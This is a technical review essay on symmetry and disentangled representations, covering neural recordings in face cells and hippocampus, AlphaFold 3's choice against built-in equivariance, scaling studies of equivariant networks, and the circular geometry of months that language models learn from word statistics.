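Recent studies in people mostly favour the population-level claim. In *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, Soulos and Isik (2024) trained a disentangling model on faces and found that its dimensions, most of which people could interpret, predicted brain-scan responses well. A scan pools the activity of many neurons, so it cannot show whether single cells carry single factors. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference behavior*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2023), following Bernardi's work, recorded individual neurons in neurosurgical patients and found abstract codes in the hippocampus. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) had participants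 chase virtual prey with a joystick. Hippocampal neurons mixed the positions of the player, the prey and the predator with the direction of gaze, but the population's geometry still allowed generalization.

Evidence from IT cortex supports the argument less clearly. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* (Zhivago and Arun, 2016) reports that an IT neuron tends to be either sharply tuned along all the dimensions tested or broadly tuned along all of them. This is hard to reconcile with a cell that tracks one factor and ignores the rest. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic images of macaques. AM neurons responded mainly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations. A code with separate parts should behave like this, but local features such as eyes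 and mouths differ from factors such as age, which alter the whole face.

A more serious complication is that the axes change over time. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* compared the axes of macaque face cells for faces with their axes for other objects, and found the two uncorrelated. At first the cells encoded faces like any other object, along axes suited to detecting that a face was present. About 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, they switched to different, more varied axes for faces. The 2021 study counted spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds, so its single response value for each neuron and face averages across the switch. The finding also makes it less likely that the face code is a template for objects in general, as Higgins and her coauthors had hoped in that study.

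### From separate axes to symmetry groups

These recordings show axis-like responses in face cells, a partial match between single cells and β-VAE units, and roughly factorized codes for task variables elsewhere. Higgins and colleagues infer from the earlier recordings that the brain may be learning representations that reflect the world's symmetries. The face recordings are poorly suited to support that inference because the photographs in the 2021 study were all frontal, centred and normally lit, so they included little variation from the most familiar symmetry transformations, such as moving or turning an object. The photographs differed mostly in whose face they showed, and changing a face's shape or apparent gender, unlike moving it, can turn it into someone else's.

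Equivariance alone is also too easy a test. Any code that loses no information satisfies f(g·w) = g·f(w) for some rule, however complicated, because one can always decode the state, transform it and encode it again. A more informative test is whether one simple rule works across many objects.

An experimenter could test this with rotation by recording from the same IT cells while a monkey views objects that it already knows from every side, in many orientations. The experimenter would use some of the objects and starting views to estimate one matrix for a quarter turn about the vertical axis and another for a quarter turn about a horizontal axis. If the code is linear and reflects the rotation group, the same matrices should predict responses to the remaining objects and views. The order of these turns matters, so multiplying the matrices in each order should also give a different prediction,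 correct for that sequence of turns. A code that keeps orientation separate from colour could still fail both tests.

An experimenter could distinguish the symmetry explanation from the multi-task one by training one group of monkeys to judge orientation and another to judge only colour, using the same images. If the matrices work only in the first group, the task is the better explanation. If they work in both, the case for a code shaped by the world's symmetries is much stronger.

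## Tests at scale, 2022 to 2026

Machine learning researchers can test the value of a symmetry more directly than neuroscientists can. They can train two networks on the same task, build the symmetry into only one, and compare the errors as data and computing power grow. The 2022 review claimed that data augmentation usually works less well than a symmetric architecture. It gave no figures for large models, but several teams have since supplied some.

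### AlphaFold 3 without built-in rotations

Google DeepMind, Higgins's employer, made the best-known decision against building in a symmetry. Its AlphaFold systems predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Rotating a protein changes the coordinates of its atoms but not the molecule, so a network that reads raw coordinates may treat the rotated protein as a different one. AlphaFold 2 avoided this with a module equivariant to rotations and shifts, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains.

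AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, replaces that module with a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover the true positions of atoms from noisy ones. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) write that the architecture did not need equivariance to rotations and shifts, so they left it out to keep the design simple. They had already noticed that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's module hardly reduced accuracy. The new module instead randomly rotates and shifts the coordinates, a form of data augmentation.

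AlphaFold 3, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, clearly outperformed strong specialized methods in all but one category, so leading accuracy does not require that symmetry. But the team also changed much of the rest of the system, so this was not a controlled test, and a symmetric version might have done better still.

### Two studies of scaling

A network's error L usually falls as a power of the training compute C: L = F/C^γ. A built-in symmetry could lower F, which would reduce the error by the same factor at every scale. It could also raise the scaling exponent γ, which would make its advantage grow with scale. The review's counting argument suggests a lower F. If a symmetry makes each example as useful as eight, the network behaves as if it had eight times the data, which divides the error by a constant under a power law.

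Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with one designed to respect rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Each network received the positions of several solid objects at two moments as they fell and collided, and had to predict their positions at the next. Over training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the symmetric network's loss was about half that of the ordinary one. The scaling exponents were 0.236 for the symmetric network and 0.268 for the ordinary one, a difference within the margin of error.

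Half the loss is a large advantage, because the ordinary transformer, with an exponent of 0.268, needs 2^(1/0.268), or about 13 times, as much compute to halve its loss. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealized operations, not training time. Two of their models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, and the symmetric network ran particularly inefficiently. On existing hardware, most of the thirteenfold saving could disappear. It is also unclear whether the advantage would last at larger scales. The two fitted curves, taken literally, meet at about 10²⁷ operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the gap could also widen.

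To study data efficiency, they fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and reduced the number of distinct examples. The ordinary transformer fell further behind the symmetric network, but augmentation closed the gap after thousands of training passes over a small data set. With a single pass over a large data set, augmentation made no difference, and the symmetric network kept its lead. In this experiment, the review's claim about augmentation fails when data is scarce and compute is plentiful.

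Both networks had built-in structure. Each treats the objects' surfaces as a set of small triangles, whose order does not affect the prediction. Augmentation could hardly teach this symmetry, since even 20 triangles have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Both networks also move each object as a rigid whole. The study therefore measured what spatial symmetry adds to a design that already contains a good deal of knowledge about the problem.

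Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks on 34 million molecular samples to predict a molecule's energy, which is invariant under rotation, and the force on each atom, which rotates with the molecule. They compared an unconstrained network, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, with three that have it. The last two columns below follow from the exponents they report. The final column applies when data, not network size, is the limit.

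| Network | Geometric information it uses | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from 1,000 times the compute | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions | 0.142 | 2.7-fold | 9.4 times as much |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 3.3-fold | 5.9 times as much |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 5.8-fold | 4.0 times as much |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors, which capture finer directional detail | 0.403 | 16-fold | 2.5 times as much |

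A thousandfold increase in compute widens the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN about sixfold. The symmetric networks also scaled better when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training hours on the same hardware, which answers the main practical objection to the study by Brehmer and colleagues.

Augmentation did not close this gap. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, adding rotated copies stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting, but its exponent stayed at about 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing. They also tried the remaining approach from the 2022 review, changing the training objective, by penalizing the unconstrained network for errors on rotated copies of each molecule. The compute exponent also did not change. They tested only one simple penalty, so other objectives might do better.

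Symmetry alone cannot explain these results, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet eSEN's exponent is more than twice EGNN's. Much of the benefit must come from how finely a network can describe geometry. The reduction in input dimensions is also too small to explain the benefit. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and ignoring its orientation removes only three of them. If the exponent were inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as in one theory of scaling, it would rise by about 5%. Instead, EGNN's exponent is 22% higher than the unconstrained network's, and eSEN's is almost three times as high as the unconstrained network's.

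The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their symmetric network can express free fall with very little computation, but that reducing the loss further depends on detecting collisions precisely, which takes much the same kind of computation as in an ordinary transformer. That would keep the symmetric network's advantage from growing. In a molecule, by contrast, the force on every atom depends on directions and angles. The comparison networks also differ. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train ordinary transformers stably on their task at larger sizes, so they used an unconstrained network that passes messages between neighbouring atoms, which may be a weaker baseline.

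In their tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) call the evidence conflicting and reject any general rule for or against built-in symmetry. They note that symmetric networks are often slower and harder to tune. They also describe cases where a symmetric network improves faster as data grows but one trained with data augmentation is more accurate when data is scarce, contrary to the usual intuition that symmetry helps most with little data.

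### Symmetry learned from text

Networks can also learn symmetries that their designers did not build in. Researchers have found that language models arrange the months in a circle and encode the latitude and longitude of cities. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, attribute these representations to a symmetry in the statistics of language.

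They began with word embeddings, simple models that give each word a vector based only on which words appear near it. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P_i the frequency of word i. The models depend on a table with the entries

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry M_ij in the table is positive if words i and j appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they appear together less often. When both words are months, the entry depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February appear together about as often as November and December. So M_ij is approximately C(i − j) for some function C, and moving every month forward by one barely changes the table.

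The vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that the table, used as a matrix, only rescales. For a table of this kind, the eigenvectors are waves. With the months numbered from 1 to 12,

Σ_j C(i − j) cos(30j°) = λ cos(30i°), where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(30d°).

The sine satisfies the same equation with the same λ, so the waves come in pairs. Month m has the coordinates a₁cos(30m°) and a₁sin(30m°), then a₂cos(60m°) and a₂sin(60m°), and so on. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first pair traces the largest circle. Moving forward one month rotates the first pair by 30 degrees and the second by 60.

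This is the linear code that the 2018 definition allows for an object on a circular track with twelve places, but here it appears in models trained only on text, with no disentangling objective. The same mathematics predicts an open curve for historical years, which do not wrap around, and slowly varying patterns across the map for US states. Karkada and colleagues found all these shapes in word embeddings and inside large language models.

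Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often words appear near each other in Wikipedia and removed every entry that paired two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and enough such words identify the time of year.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to a much wider range of groups, including those in which the order of operations matters. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, they measured a median turn of 31 degrees per month in the first pair and 66 in the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. They also studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every note by the same interval, and inversion exchanges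 major and minor chords. Together these operations form a group with the same structure as the symmetries of a regular twelve-sided polygon, a larger group of the same kind as D4. A perfectly symmetric table of chord co-occurrences would need only 19 numbers instead of 300, and those 19 account for 82% of the variation in the real table. The predicted arrangement includes the circle of fifths from music theory and closely matches the learned embeddings.

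Storan and colleagues also re-examined a finding that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. If the statistics depend only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the models' representations should contain both the objects' positions and finer wave patterns over the sphere. They found these patterns in the predicted order in five of seven models.

These results support the idea that good representations mirror symmetries, and they extend it to language, which the 2022 review hardly discussed. They also weaken the case for building symmetries into models, since these models learned them from data. The relevant symmetry is in the training data and need not come from physics. In the chorales, it came from composers' habits. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry. The proofs also cover only word embeddings, so for large language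 models the evidence is that the shapes match. Language models can also use context. Karkada and colleagues found that the months form a better circle in later layers when the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month.

### The fractured-representation hypothesis

A network with an orderly code for the months may still have disorderly computation elsewhere. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. These are fractured because several unconnected mechanisms handle a single concept, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other.

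Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing two networks that draw the same skull. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites. Each image is generated by a small network that computes the colour of every pixel from its position. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull in the conventional way. The two pictures look identical, but the networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight may open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the skull.

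They attribute the difference largely to the order of learning. The bred skull's ancestors were symmetric before they looked like faces, so later details built on that symmetry. The conventionally trained network was fitted directly to the finished picture and learned the two sides separately.

The experiment shows that a network can produce correct output from a poor representation, which is a serious warning for anyone who judges representations by performance. But it is weak evidence about large models, because the network was trained on every pixel of one picture and never had to handle an unseen case, and nothing in its training rewarded it for using the same mechanism on both sides. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but leave that experiment to others.

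Their examples from larger models are suggestive. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both. It may have had one general method for addition, or only separate methods that covered more cases. In 2025 an OpenAI image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

The hypothesis is compatible with the circle of months, because Karkada and colleagues describe where a model places related words, while Kumar and colleagues study the weights that do the computing. A model could arrange the months in a perfect circle and still use one mechanism to add months and an unrelated one to add hours.

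### The 2020 forecast and the need for data

Kumar and colleagues expected fracture to harm models most where examples are sparse, especially at the frontiers of knowledge, where models would handle new material poorly. In mathematics, however, AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, contrary to both this expectation and Higgins's 2020 forecast. The hypothesis could still be true of these systems' internal representations, but fracture has evidently not prevented mathematical discoveries. Higgins's other example, working out how best to run a democracy, has no agreed answer to check a model against.

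The success in mathematics does not test scale alone, because training methods also changed. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, which needs no labels and is close to the unsupervised objective that Higgins thought was missing. That objective was already in use by 2020, when the paper that introduced GPT-3, which Kumar and colleagues quote, described a recent trend towards pretrained language representations. Developers have since added reinforcement learning. These results fit her view that the objective matters a great deal, but the objective that worked was not designed to disentangle anything.

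Higgins's criticism that AI systems need too much data has held up better. Large models' success in mathematics does not refute it, because they train on far more text than anyone could read. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues still listed inefficient use of examples among the known problems of large models, though they did not say how much of it is due to fractured representations.

The star study gives a rough idea of how much text it takes to learn a symmetry. Storan and colleagues found the celestial sphere only faintly in four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, which they had selected because their word statistics reflected positions in the sky. Their simulations suggest that it would take 32 to 64 times as much similar text, roughly 4 to 8 million words, to make the sphere as clear as it is in a large language model. Ordinary text is less informative, since the 17-million-word Wikipedia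 sample showed no detectable trace of the sphere. A designer who already knows the symmetry can build in the sphere with only 376 numbers, two angles for each of the 188 stars and constellations.
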